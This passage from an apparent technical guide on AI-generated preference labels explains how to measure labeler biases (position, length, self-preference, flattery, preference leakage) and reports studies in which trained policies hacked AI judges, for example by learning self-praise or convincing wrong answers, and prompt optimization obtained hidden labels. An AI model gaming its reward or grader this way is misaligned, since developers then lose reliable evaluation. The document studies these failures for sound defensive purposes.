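Lee and colleagues averaged this effect out by labeling every pair in both orders. A developer can use the same two runs to measure it. Suppose the developer draws 1,000 pairs at random from the invented batch of 200,000 and gets these results:

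| | Choice with A shown first | Choice with B shown first | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable for A | A | A | 410 |
| Stable for B | B | B | 380 |
| First position both times | A | B | 165 |
| Second position both times | B | A | 45 |

The labeler chose the same response in both orders for 790 pairs and changed its choice for 210. The reversal rate is therefore 21 percent, with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, so about 42,000 labels in the batch would have been different if the responses had appeared in the opposite order.

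Reversals can occur because the labeler favors one position or because it has no clear preference between the responses. But a lack of preference alone would produce about equal numbers of first-position and second-position reversals, and the actual counts, 165 and 45, are far too uneven. Over both runs, the labeler chose the first response 1,120 times out of 2,000, or 56 percent. Norman and colleagues define position bias as the distance of this share from one half, which is 0.06 here. This measure is a poor substitute for the reversal rate, because a labeler with 105 reversals of each kind would have a position bias of zero and still reverse on 21 percent of pairs. The developer should also rerun the pairs in the same order. If only 30 labels change, randomness in the labeler's output explains few of the 210 reversals.

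Simple indecision alone cannot explain a reversal rate above one half. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) models an indecisive judge as one that picks its favorite response with probability p in each order, independently. Such a judge reverses with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 0.5. A judge that ignores the content and picks the first response with probability q reverses with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is at least 0.5. In the paper's tests of four older families of open-weight models, 55.4 percent of pairs reversed. The rate for Gemma 2 was 78.8 percent, which matches a judge that ignores the content and picks the first response 88 percent of the time.

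When labels are probabilities, the order of the responses can also change a label without reversing it. In the wine-stain example, the labeler chose response A in both orders, but showing A first raised its probability from 0.64 to 0.80. The average of this difference over all pairs is worth reporting with the reversal rate.

The broadest recent comparison, by Norman and colleagues, covered 21 judges released up to March 2026. On MT-Bench, a set of comparisons with expert human judgments, position bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Newer models generally did better, though GPT-5.4 still had a bias of 0.083. Among the 16 judges whose reversals were counted, the median reversal rate was 9 percent on MT-Bench and 17 percent on the harder JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues switched off written reasoning in the models that have it built in, so those models might do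 better in normal use.

Rates are higher on other tasks. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which concerns advertising in AI responses, eight judges gave inconsistent verdicts after a swap an average of 31.4 percent of the time, counting ties that became preferences. In *FiRE* (2026), a study of machine translation, about a third of verdicts on individual criteria changed. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports the highest rate, 78.7 percent, for an old model, GPT-4o-mini, on one set of long texts.

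A model's position bias can vary with the material. On a set of news summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 795 pairs where Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly followed position, and the model chose the second response in all but one of them. Yet Norman and colleagues measured a position bias of only 0.041 for the same model on MT-Bench. A developer therefore needs to run the test on the batch itself, with the prompt that produced the labels.

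### Stable labels that are wrong

A labeler that always prefers the longer response passes the swap test because it chooses that response in both orders. Repeating the comparison in the same order is an even weaker test. In the comparison by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B had the worst position bias of all the judges but the highest agreement with itself on repeated runs, at 0.992.

The invented batch shows how many errors can remain among stable labels. Suppose its 78 percent agreement with people was measured by labeling each pair once, with the two responses in random order. If a pair reverses, one order gives the label a person would choose and the other doesn't, so the label disagrees with the person half the time. The 42,000 reversals account for about 21,000 of the 44,000 disagreements. The other 23,000 are among the 158,000 stable pairs, so removing every reversal would raise agreement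 only to 85.4 percent.

### Length and formatting

A labeler can be right to choose a longer response, since longer responses often contain more useful detail, but it makes an error when it rewards length itself. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which some AI judges gave long medical responses high scores even when the responses answered unrelated questions.

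The simplest check compares how often the labeler and people choose the longer response. If the labeler chooses it in 64 percent of pairs and people choose it in 57 percent of the same pairs, the developer has a gap of 7 percentage points to explain. Without human labels, the developer can look separately at pairs matched for length, such as those whose responses are within 10 percent of each other. Suppose a new policy writes longer responses than the old one. If the new policy wins 70 percent of all pairs between them but only 55 percent of the matched pairs, length probably explains much of its lead. Other differences could also contribute, because prompts that produce responses of similar length may differ from the rest in other ways.

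Editing the responses is a cleaner test for length and formatting bias. The developer can pad one response with repetition, or turn its headings and bullet points into plain paragraphs, and then have the AI label the pair again. The developer can then report the share of labels that change in favor of the padded or more heavily formatted version, minus the share that change the other way.

Recent studies disagree about how much length matters. Ansari and colleagues had eight current models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practicing doctors and then rank one another's answers. Answers twice as long ranked an average of 1.31 places higher out of eight, after adjusting for the question, the judge, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position. In simulated six-turn consultations, they ranked 3 places higher. These are associations, and longer medical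 answers may well be better. Blinded review by physicians could show whether they are, but it was still incomplete.

Norman and colleagues, by contrast, found a correlation of less than 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for each of their 21 judges. This is surprisingly low, since even good judges would tend to favor longer responses if those were more complete, and they warn against applying the result to other rubrics and tasks. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) found a mild effect: the longer response won 53.7 percent of about 149,000 comparisons. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no bonus for long answers under a detailed rubric. Specific criteria may make a labeler less likely to reward length, but these studies differ in too many other ways to establish that.

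### Writing by the labeler or a related model

A labeler may also favor writing that resembles its own. When both responses in a pair come from the same policy, any preference for that policy's style applies to both and largely cancels out. The preference becomes a source of bias when the responses come from different models, or when one sounds more like the labeler.

Judges probably favor their own answers because the text is familiar, rather than because they recognize the author. When Ansari and colleagues told judges which model had written each answer, the judges' preference for their own answers fell slightly, so hiding the names offers little protection. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each response was to the judge. On average, judges assigned about twice the probability per token (a word or part of a word) to text from their own model family. Accounting for predictability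 reduced the estimated effect of family by 61 percent. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, because predictable text might also be better.

It is tempting to measure the bias by how often a labeler picks its own family's responses, but a family that writes well deserves to win often. The solution is to hold the response fixed and change the judge. If P(j, c) is the average support that judge j gives to responses from family c, the bias of family f is

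P(f, f) − average of P(j, f) over the other judges j

Awuni and colleagues tested whether AI judges favor responses from their own model family. Judges from four families compared responses to 194 prompts in both orders, making 9,312 judgments, and no judge saw its own responses. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others gave a bias of 0.160 for Qwen and −0.004 for Yi, whose bias was hidden because its responses were weak. Comparing different judges' support for the same responses gave a bias of 0.076 for both. Qwen's responses got 0.620 from the Qwen judge and 0.544 from the others, while Yi's got 0.497 from the Yi judge and 0.421 from the others. The bias averaged 6.7 percentage points across the four families, and adding human judgments of quality to the analysis didn't reduce it.

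Ansari and colleagues applied the same idea to current judges, subtracting the rank a judge gave its own answer from the average rank the seven others gave it. All eight judges favored their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The figure was 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.97 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.32 for Qwen3.8-27B. These figures don't allow a fair comparison between judges, because the others already ranked Opus's answers about second on average. Opus could therefore raise its own answers by only one place, and did so nearly every time. The measure also uses the other judges as the standard, and they may share errors.

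Narrower grading tasks show less of this bias. In *CAREBench* (2026), which covers child safety, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were modestly more lenient toward responses from their own model families, but not enough to change the overall comparison between models. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* found no consistent self-preference in GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. When both graded the same answers, Luna scored its own 0.013 higher than Sonnet did, but Sonnet scored its own 0.022 lower than Luna did.

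Developers can test the labeler by relabeling a sample with a model from another company. If the pairs mix responses from several models, developers should check whether the disagreements favor models from the labeler's family. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) sensibly reports a bias only if the judge differs from a control judge of an unrelated family in the predicted direction and the 95 percent interval for the difference excludes zero.

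### Preference leakage

A judge can also favor a model that was trained on data from a related model. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied three cases, in which the model that generates the training data and the judge are the same model, one descends from the other, or both belong to the same family. The trained model, called the student, picks up the generator's stylistic habits, and the judge rewards them.

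In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote responses to the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of a small model, the student, on each teacher's responses, then had the larger models judge the students against one another. The leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeds its average win rate across that judge and one other. A student that wins 60 percent of comparisons with its teacher judging and 40 percent with the other judge averages 50 percent, so its score is 20 percent.

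For students based on Mistral 7B, the score was 23.6 percent with GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers and judges, but −0.1 percent with GPT-4o and Llama. In the GPT-4o and Gemini pairing, replacing the judges with other models from the same series as the teachers reduced the score to 8.9 percent, and replacing them with models from an older series reduced it to 2.8 percent.

Leakage was much lower, at 5.2 percent, in the experiment closest to RLAIF. The student first learned from human-written text, and the two larger models then supplied only preference labels, which the researchers used for DPO. If the students are evenly matched, 5.2 percent leakage is equivalent to win rates of about 52.6 and 47.4 percent. The experiment tested only one pair of labelers from 2024, so it is weak evidence about current ones, but it suggests that a policy picks up less of the labeler's style from labels than from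 text.

The judges couldn't reliably identify their own students' writing, but a small classifier trained to do so identified which of three students had written a response 82.4 percent of the time. When a third model rewrote the responses to remove their style, leakage between the GPT and Gemini judges fell from 17.5 to 9.0 percent. Removing the formatting instead lowered it to 9.8 percent. A developer can rewrite a sample of responses in the same way, check that their content hasn't changed, and count how many labels change.

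Leakage also affects the final test of a policy, which may look better than it is if the model that labeled its training data also grades it. *CoEval* (2026) avoids the most obvious form of this by excluding every judge from the same company as the model under test. For RLAIF, the developer would also have to exclude the labeler and any related models, whichever company made the policy.

### Planted pairs, confidence and flattery

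Like the checks so far, planted pairs show that a label depends on something it shouldn't, but they also show which label is right, which the earlier checks don't always do. The developer takes a good response, makes a copy with one definite error, and puts the pair among the ordinary ones. In the wine-stain example, the copy might recommend bleach for wool while keeping the same length, format and tone. If the labeler picks the wrong response in 12 of 200 planted pairs, its error rate on them is 6 percent, with a standard error of 1.7 percentage points.

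Testing labelers on questions with known answers can reveal differences that don't show up in ordinary preference data. JudgeBench labels record which response is objectively correct, in areas such as mathematics and coding. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Opus 4.6 did about equally well on MT-Bench, matching human preferences 84.1 and 84.8 percent of the time, but scored 66.4 and 95.6 percent respectively on JudgeBench.

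Planted pairs are also a good way to test whether a labeler favors confident answers. A plausible reason it might is that confident writing is often correct, so the labeler treats tone as evidence. This explanation is not established, but the test doesn't depend on it. The developer writes each pair in two versions. In the first, both responses have the same neutral tone. In the second, the wrong response uses "definitely" and the right one uses "I think." If the labeler chooses the wrong response in 6 of 100 pairs in the neutral version and 21 of the same 100 in the second, the change in tone has added 15 errors.

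To test for flattery, the developer varies the user's stated opinion. The prompt might say, "I'm fairly sure bleach is fine on wool." One response praises the user's instinct and recommends bleach, and the other politely corrects the mistake. A control version of the pair leaves out the user's opinion and the praise. The difference in the labeler's error rate between the two versions measures how much it rewards agreement with the user. A labeler may treat agreement as helpfulness, particularly if its instructions mention being supportive.

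Each planted pair should appear in both orders so position doesn't distort the result. Someone other than the labeler should write the errors, since a model may plant only errors it can detect. Even then, deliberate errors tend to be more clear-cut than natural ones, so a 6 percent error rate on planted pairs doesn't mean 6 percent of the batch is wrong. Comparing versions of the same pair is more informative than either rate alone.

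### The wording of the rubric

Changes to a prompt that make no difference to a human reader can change the labeler's output. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes an experiment on mathematical comparisons in which words such as "more" and "less" pulled models' answers toward the word in the question, even when the questions were logically equivalent. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that verdicts also shift with the order in which a rubric lists its possible scores and its criteria.

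To test this, the rubric's author writes three or four versions with the same meaning, and the developer relabels a sample with each. One version should put the criteria in a different order. Another should ask for the *worse* response, in which case every label should flip. The developer then takes the share of labels that change and subtracts the share that change when the original prompt is rerun. If 9 percent change with a new wording and 3 percent on a rerun, the wording accounts for roughly 6 points, or 12,000 labels in the batch of 200,000. If the changes are mostly in one kind of prompt, the rubric's author should look for an ambiguous criterion before attributing the changes to the labeler.

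Ansari and colleagues tried a more drastic change on 100 of their questions, removing the rubric altogether. Judges ranked pairs of answers the same way with and without the five criteria 91.5 percent of the time. Many of those pairs were easy because the eight models differed a lot in quality, and the judges reproduced the full ranking of eight only 16.1 percent of the time. Judges also favored their own answers about as much without the rubric (by 1.26 places) as with it (by 1.22).

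### Several labelers voting together

Taking a majority vote among several language models may not correct one labeler's biases, because the models learn from overlapping data by similar methods and tend to fail on the same items. If nine labelers were each right 85 percent of the time and made independent errors, their majority would be right 99.4 percent of the time, but shared errors make the vote less accurate.

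*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this on 1,000 items with known labels. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of them, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The paper converts the overlap into a number of effective votes,

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, n is 2.18. In other words, averaging the nine steadies the result about as much as averaging two independent judges would.

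*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) extended the question to a much larger and more current panel of 32 models from ten companies, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Grok 4.6 and Kimi K3. The models judged 1,000 items from each of three sets in ChaosNLI, which has 100 human labels per item. In two of the sets, the judge decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or leaves it open. In the third, it chooses the better of two explanations for a pair of observations. Each model answered separately, with a single word or number and with its randomness setting at zero.

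The researchers measured the panel's worth in three ways. The first is the number of effective votes, treating the most common human label as correct. The second compares the panel's split of votes with the human split. For each item, they took the squared distance between the two sets of shares, then calculated how many randomly chosen people would produce the same average error. Suppose people split 60, 30 and 10 percent over three labels. The expected squared distance for one random person is 1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.54, and for m people it is 0.54 / m. If all 32 models choose the most popular label, their distance is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26, so on this item they are worth 0.54 / 0.26, or about two people, the same as a single model making that choice.

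The third measure is the diversity of the panel's errors, expressed as the number of randomly chosen people whose labels would vary in as many ways. It doesn't show how close the panel comes to the human split, because judges can be wrong in many ways.

| 32 judges | Sentence pairs, MNLI | Sentence pairs, SNLI | Explanations, αNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 |
| People needed to match the panel's error | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.44 |
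| People needed to match its diversity | 4.24 | 6.46 | 6.50 |

Adding more models of the same kind would barely help. If the average size and overlap of the errors stayed the same, an unlimited number of judges would be worth 2.39, 3.99 and 3.66 people on the second measure, so the 32 judges had already reached at least 94 percent of the limit. Because the judges shared errors, averaging left between 34 and 44 percent of the variation in those errors, compared with about 3 percent if the errors had been uncorrelated. In a check on 1,000 online comments, a different panel of 32 judging whether each comment was toxic was worth only 1.49 people on the second measure and 2.84 on the third.

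All these tasks are classification rather than preference labeling, so the numbers don't transfer directly to a batch of preference pairs. People also disagree on many of the items, and the models couldn't write out their reasoning. Still, the study is a good reason not to treat 32 matching AI labels as 32 independent confirmations. Pairs with unanimous labels need some human review too, because a vote can't reveal an error that the whole panel shares.

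Choosing a panel's judges carefully helps more than adding judges. Li, Yu and Li tried every possible panel of five and seven judges and found that the panel of the individually most accurate models was never the best. Replacing one or two of those models with weaker ones that made different errors increased the diversity measure by 25 to 56 percent and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. They chose and tested the panels on the same items, so the gains would probably be smaller on new data.

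## What goes wrong when AI labels are treated as human gold labels

The best argument for treating AI labels as gold labels is that they seem to work as well as human labels for training. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, policies trained on AI labels did about as well as those trained on human labels. AI labels are also far cheaper and more consistent than human labels, since people often disagree. A developer might reasonably ask why the two should be distinguished.

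An AI labeler that answers the same question consistently can still give a different answer when the question takes another form, just as people do. Its consistency is therefore weaker evidence for its labels than it seems. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), human and AI annotators rated each response separately and also ranked the two responses in each pair. The ratings contradicted the ranking in 60 percent of comparisons for both groups. Two random choices between A and B would disagree only half the time, so some of these contradictions were probably pairs with equal ratings.

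The argument from training results is stronger. These results show that AI labels can be good enough for a particular task, labeler and amount of training. To be interchangeable with human labels, AI labels would also need to have similar patterns of errors, because the effect of errors on training depends on their pattern.

### Two labelers with 80 percent agreement

Suppose two labelers each match a reliable human reference on 80 percent of the invented batch of 200,000 pairs. Each gets 40,000 labels wrong.

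The first labeler makes random errors. It arrives at the label a person would give, then flips it with probability e. If people prefer response A with probability p, the label favors A either because the person would choose A and there is no flip, or because the person would choose B and there is one:

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = p(1 − 2e) + e

With p = 0.8 and e = 0.2, the new probability is 0.68, so response A still wins, but by a smaller margin. The same holds for any e below one half, because the new probability minus one half equals (1 − 2e)(p − ½), which has the same sign as p − ½.

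Even random errors increase the number of labels needed. If they lower the measured preference for A from 0.8 to 0.68, it takes about 3.8 times as many labels to establish with the same confidence that A is better. Random errors also compress large differences more than small ones. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the score gap for a preference of 0.8 falls from 1.39 to 0.75, while the gap for a near-certain preference of 0.99 falls from 4.60 to 1.35. The larger gap goes from more than three times the smaller one to less than twice, so training penalizes the worst responses too little.

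The second labeler always chooses the longer response. If the longer response is better in 160,000 pairs, this labeler also scores 80 percent:

| Correct labels | Random errors | Always chooses the longer |
|---|---|---|
| Longer response is better (160,000 pairs) | 128,000 | 160,000 |
| Shorter response is better (40,000 pairs) | 32,000 | 0 |
| Agreement rate | 80% | 80% |

The first labeler gives the reward model 32,000 correct examples of a short response beating a longer one, while the second gives it none. A reward model can fit the second labeler's labels perfectly using length alone, and more labels of this kind would only strengthen the reward model's reliance on length. In the wine-stain example, it would score the long response that recommends bleach higher.

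Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* that mixing a small set of human labels into a large set of AI labels doesn't generally correct the bias. If people relabeled 5,000 random pairs from the batch, about 1,000 of the new labels would favor a better, shorter response, but the file would still contain 39,000 labels that favor a worse, longer one.

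An experiment by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* supports the view that random errors do limited damage. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges and trained much smaller reward models on its choices. As they increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, the best improvement they could get grew roughly with √(log M). When they drew the labels at random from Bradley–Terry probabilities, 33.6 percent differed from the noiseless labels, but the improvement still followed the same kind of curve, with a slightly looser fit.

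If random errors made 200,000 labels only as useful as 53,000 clean ones, the achievable improvement would fall by only about 6 percent under the simplest form of this law. But Bradley–Terry noise is milder than flipping labels uniformly, because it mostly affects pairs of nearly equal quality, where a wrong label matters least. Aouad and colleagues also didn't test systematic errors, and their noisy labels still favored the better response on average.

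### How optimization amplifies errors

Errors in the reward model matter more as training proceeds, because training makes high-scoring responses more common, including those that score higher than they should. Over-optimization occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising but the quality of the responses falls.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this without paying for human labels. They treated a 6-billion-parameter reward model's scores as the true, or "gold", measure of quality. This model labeled 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimized responses against each proxy using both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

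The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score continued to rise. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one. The gold score then followed

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial improvement and β the effect that later reverses it. With best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.1, it would peak at d = 5 and return to its starting value at d = 10. Larger proxies and more training data delayed or reduced the decline. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, and it didn't raise the gold score attainable at a given distance from the original policy, although Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings.

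They also explain why simple random noise can't account for the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score X plus independent noise Z. Choosing responses with high proxy scores partly selects for good responses and partly for lucky noise. If both are normally distributed, each extra point of proxy score brings an average of

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

points of gold score. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the gold score, that is 0.8 points. The gold score lags behind the proxy but never falls. Since it did fall in the experiments, the proxy's errors must have been of another kind, or the noise must have had a less convenient distribution.

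This experiment also gives reason for caution about human labels. Over-optimization occurred even though every training label was correct by definition, because the reward model learned from a limited number of examples. More data and a larger reward model reduce that problem, but they don't remove a labeler's bias, because they only make the reward model match the labeler more closely.

Skipping the reward model doesn't avoid over-optimization either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in quality, as judged by GPT-4, in policies trained directly on preference pairs. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length in the training objective didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

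Newer experiments use a language model to score responses during training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gave such a judge a known bias by adding 0.5 to the score of any response with a chosen feature: certain words, a blessing, praise for itself, or a particular format. In six of eight runs, the policy, Qwen3-4B, learned to exploit the bonus, and the score with the bonus kept rising while the score without it stalled or fell. In the other two runs, the rewarded feature may have been too rare for the policy to discover.

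The exploitation began between step 68 and step 478. It tended to begin sooner when the rewarded feature was more common in good responses early in training, presumably because training reinforced the two together. If this pattern holds generally, a length bias should emerge early, since longer responses are often better. However, there were only six runs, and the 0.5 bonus was large given that any score above 0.5 counted as success.

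In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied AI judges with naturally occurring errors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science prompts and had one AI judge mark which rubric criteria each response met. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the marks but was not used in training. Before training, the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 82.9 percent of medical criteria and wrongly marked 10.3 percent as met.

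Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the policy had just begun to get credit. All three panel members rejected 39 percent of these new medical credits at the first check and 65 percent by the end. In science, the share rose from 63 to 75 percent. New credits are a selected group, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the 10.3 percent. But the increase shows that the judge became less reliable on what the policy was learning, which an agreement rate measured before training would not have revealed.

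A stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on about 92 percent of criteria. The panel rejected 15 to 21 percent of the new credits it gave in medicine and 19 to 28 percent in science, and neither rate trended upward. A better labeler thus substantially reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. These results come from one training run per setting. The panel also consists of AI models, though its members agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another.

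The training score gave little warning of the policy's decline. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, it was still rising at or near the end of the run, even though the policy's HealthBench score had peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They measured how much the policy's behavior changed when they put the rubric in its prompt. This difference stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked.

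A second judge still helps distinguish over-optimization from ordinary leniency. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge from another model family every 20 steps. If one judge is more lenient by a constant amount, its score curve is higher but has the same shape. If the training judge's scores rise while the second judge's fall, the policy is over-optimizing for the training judge.

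Similar failures can occur when developers optimize a prompt instead of a model's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes production systems in which automated prompt optimization copied the judge's phrasing and obtained labels that should have been hidden.

### When related models label the data and grade the result

The usual way to catch these errors is to test the finished product, but the test may have the same bias as the labels. Consider the two labelers with 80 percent agreement again, and suppose that a reward model learns everything it can from each. For the first labeler, it averages out the random flips and recovers the human preference. For the second, it learns to prefer length. The developer then tests both reward models on labels held back from training:

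| Accuracy of the reward model | Trained on random errors | Trained on length bias |
|---|---|---|
| On held-back AI labels | 80% | 100% |
| On human reference labels | 100% | 80% |

Testing on AI labels ranks the two reward models in the wrong order. The biased one gets a perfect score because the test labels share its bias, while the good one loses points for disagreeing with random mistakes in the labels. Real reward models would score below these ideal figures. A high score on the labeler's own held-out labels shows only that the reward model has learned to predict the labeler.

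The same can happen when an AI judge grades the policy. Wang and colleagues trained one policy with a bonus for self-praise and another without a bonus. On a test of following instructions, the policy trained with the bonus scored 23.7 and the other scored 33.3. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of responses, the policy trained with the bonus scored higher, at 10.5 compared with 8.5. They suggest that self-praise also raises scores from the Arena-Hard judge. They didn't test this explanation, and a two-point difference between single runs could have other causes.

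Using a different model as the grader may not help if it follows the same rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel compare the medical policy trained with the stronger judge against the original model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 percent when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

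The reason may be that about 90 percent of the rubric's weight was on things a response should contain, and less than 9 percent was on avoiding errors and other faults. The policy learned to write longer responses with more claims, including more false ones. This evidence is correlational, and the judges without a rubric may also be biased, but the two evaluations can't both be measuring overall quality.

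Judges from different families can also make the same mistakes. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) studied judges that see a proposed answer but have no correct answer to compare it with. They tended to reward plausibility, and policies trained on their verdicts learned to produce convincing wrong answers. Stronger judges and groups of judges didn't fix this, but the rate of accepting wrong answers fell from 71.9 to 1.2 percent when the judge had to work out its own answer before reading the policy's. This method works better for questions with a definite answer than for preferences.

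The same problem arises in other fields. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of methods for making web content more prominent in AI answers, says the risk is greatest when one model rewrites the content, answers the question and scores the result. It recommends using separate model families, having humans score a sample, and keeping at least one measure that needs no judge, such as the number of clicks. For a chat assistant, that measure might be whether the user's code ran.

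### AI labels stored as human labels

A developer can correct for a labeler's bias only by comparing its labels with human ones. To estimate the bias, Xia and colleagues take pairs that have both kinds of label and calculate how much the training loss changes when the AI label replaces the human one. If the "human" label is a copy of the AI label, the difference for that pair is zero. If 20 percent of the reference set were copies, the estimated bias would be about 20 percent too small, and the correction would leave that share of the bias in the policy.

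The AI labels may have entered the file through contractors who secretly used a chatbot, or simply because someone merged two datasets and dropped the column that recorded their source. In either case, the error can outlast the labeler. Suppose the old labeler agrees with people on 78 percent of pairs, and its replacement on 90 percent. If their errors are independent and the human labels are correct, the two labelers agree with each other on 72.4 percent. If 20 percent of the reference labels are copies of the old labeler's answers, its measured agreement rises to 82.4 percent, as in the earlier example. The new labeler's falls to

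0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 72.4 = 86.5 percent

The new labeler's lead shrinks from 12 points to about 4. It loses points on the copied labels where it has corrected the old labeler's mistakes. If copied labels made up a little over 30 percent of the reference, the two labelers would look equally good, and the developer might see no reason to replace the old one.

When AI labels are recorded as human, their errors can also affect later reward models. Developers often keep human labels for years because they are expensive, and may give them extra weight in training. If each human label counts ten times as much as an AI label, an AI label recorded as human gets ten times its intended weight. A reviewer who suspects a problem would also be less likely to check that label, because it is recorded as already judged by a person.

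### Whose judgment the labels represent

An AI labeler's values can replace those of the people the policy is meant to serve, even if its labels are consistent and their source is clear. *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024) acknowledges that AI models have great difficulty understanding human intentions and societal values, but its method has the labeler apply a principle as broad as "best for humanity." The labeler first answers the user's question, then criticizes the other responses using its own answer as the reference, and then chooses between them.

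The paper reports that this produces high-quality feedback even with a 13-billion-parameter model, and that policies trained on the feedback did well on benchmarks. But the principle leaves almost every difficult decision to the labeler. For example, people from different families and cultures may reasonably want different advice on caring for an elderly parent, but the labeler's own answer becomes the standard for all of them.

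More specific rules reduce this freedom but don't remove it. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36.0 percent, the judge accepted a response that met only part of a requirement. In 34.6 percent, it gave credit for something the response never stated, and in 29.4 percent it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. If a criterion says that a response must both recommend cold water and warn against bleach, a judge that accepts cold water alone is applying a different rule. The people who wrote the criterion may not notice, because its wording hasn't changed.

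A labeler can also read a rule too broadly. For example, it might reject any mention of bleach under the rule against advice that could damage property. The policy may then stop recommending bleach for white cotton, where it can be appropriate. A human reviewer who made this mistake would affect only their own share of the labels, but an AI labeler could repeat it throughout the batch.

Human labels can also misrepresent users, and when annotators ignore a written policy, the AI label may be closer to what the policy's writers intended. But a developer who wants to claim that a policy reflects its users' values needs evidence from those users, and neither a contractor's label nor an AI label provides that by itself.

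### Similar policies from different labels

Some evidence suggests that a labeler doesn't need to agree closely with people to be useful. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated two-legged figure to stand, walk and run. Training used ten rounds of feedback, each with 100 labeled pairs of movement clips. In each round, about 50 people compared each pair, and the majority choice became the human label. The synthetic label was whichever clip scored higher under a hand-written reward function.

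The scores below are each policy's reward, scaled so that a policy trained directly on the hand-written function scores 1. The first number is for human labels and the second for synthetic ones.

| | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching labels, first round | 71% | 75% | 58% |
| Score after the first round | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.87 / 0.69 | 1.01 / 0.96 |
| Average score to step 190,000 | 0.59 / 0.60 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.40 / 0.42 |
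| Average score after step 190,000 | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.80 / 0.91 | 0.53 / 0.60 |

After the first round, the running task had the fewest matching labels and the smallest difference between the two policies. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that similar performance doesn't require strong agreement between labels. Choosing the pairs on which people agreed most produced worse policies than choosing pairs at random for standing and walking, and a similar policy for running.

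Two things make the first-round result less surprising. People recorded some ties and the synthetic labeler never did, so their labels differ on those pairs without strongly contradicting each other. Running is also slow to learn, so the comparison policy was probably still poor then and easy to equal. Later in training, the policies trained with human labels fell behind on all three tasks, most clearly on standing. People seem to have found it harder to choose between clips as both came closer to the goal.

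Like the results of Lee and colleagues, the experiment suggests that an agreement rate is a poor guide to how well the resulting policy performs, but it provides little evidence about language models as labelers. The synthetic labels came from the same reward function that graded the finished policies, so they were correct by definition and the human labels were the imperfect substitute. In RLAIF, by contrast, people usually set the standard and the AI labeler approximates it. A programmer can also write down the goal of a simulated walker, but not what makes a good answer to a question about grief or tax law.

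### How much of the gain comes from the labels

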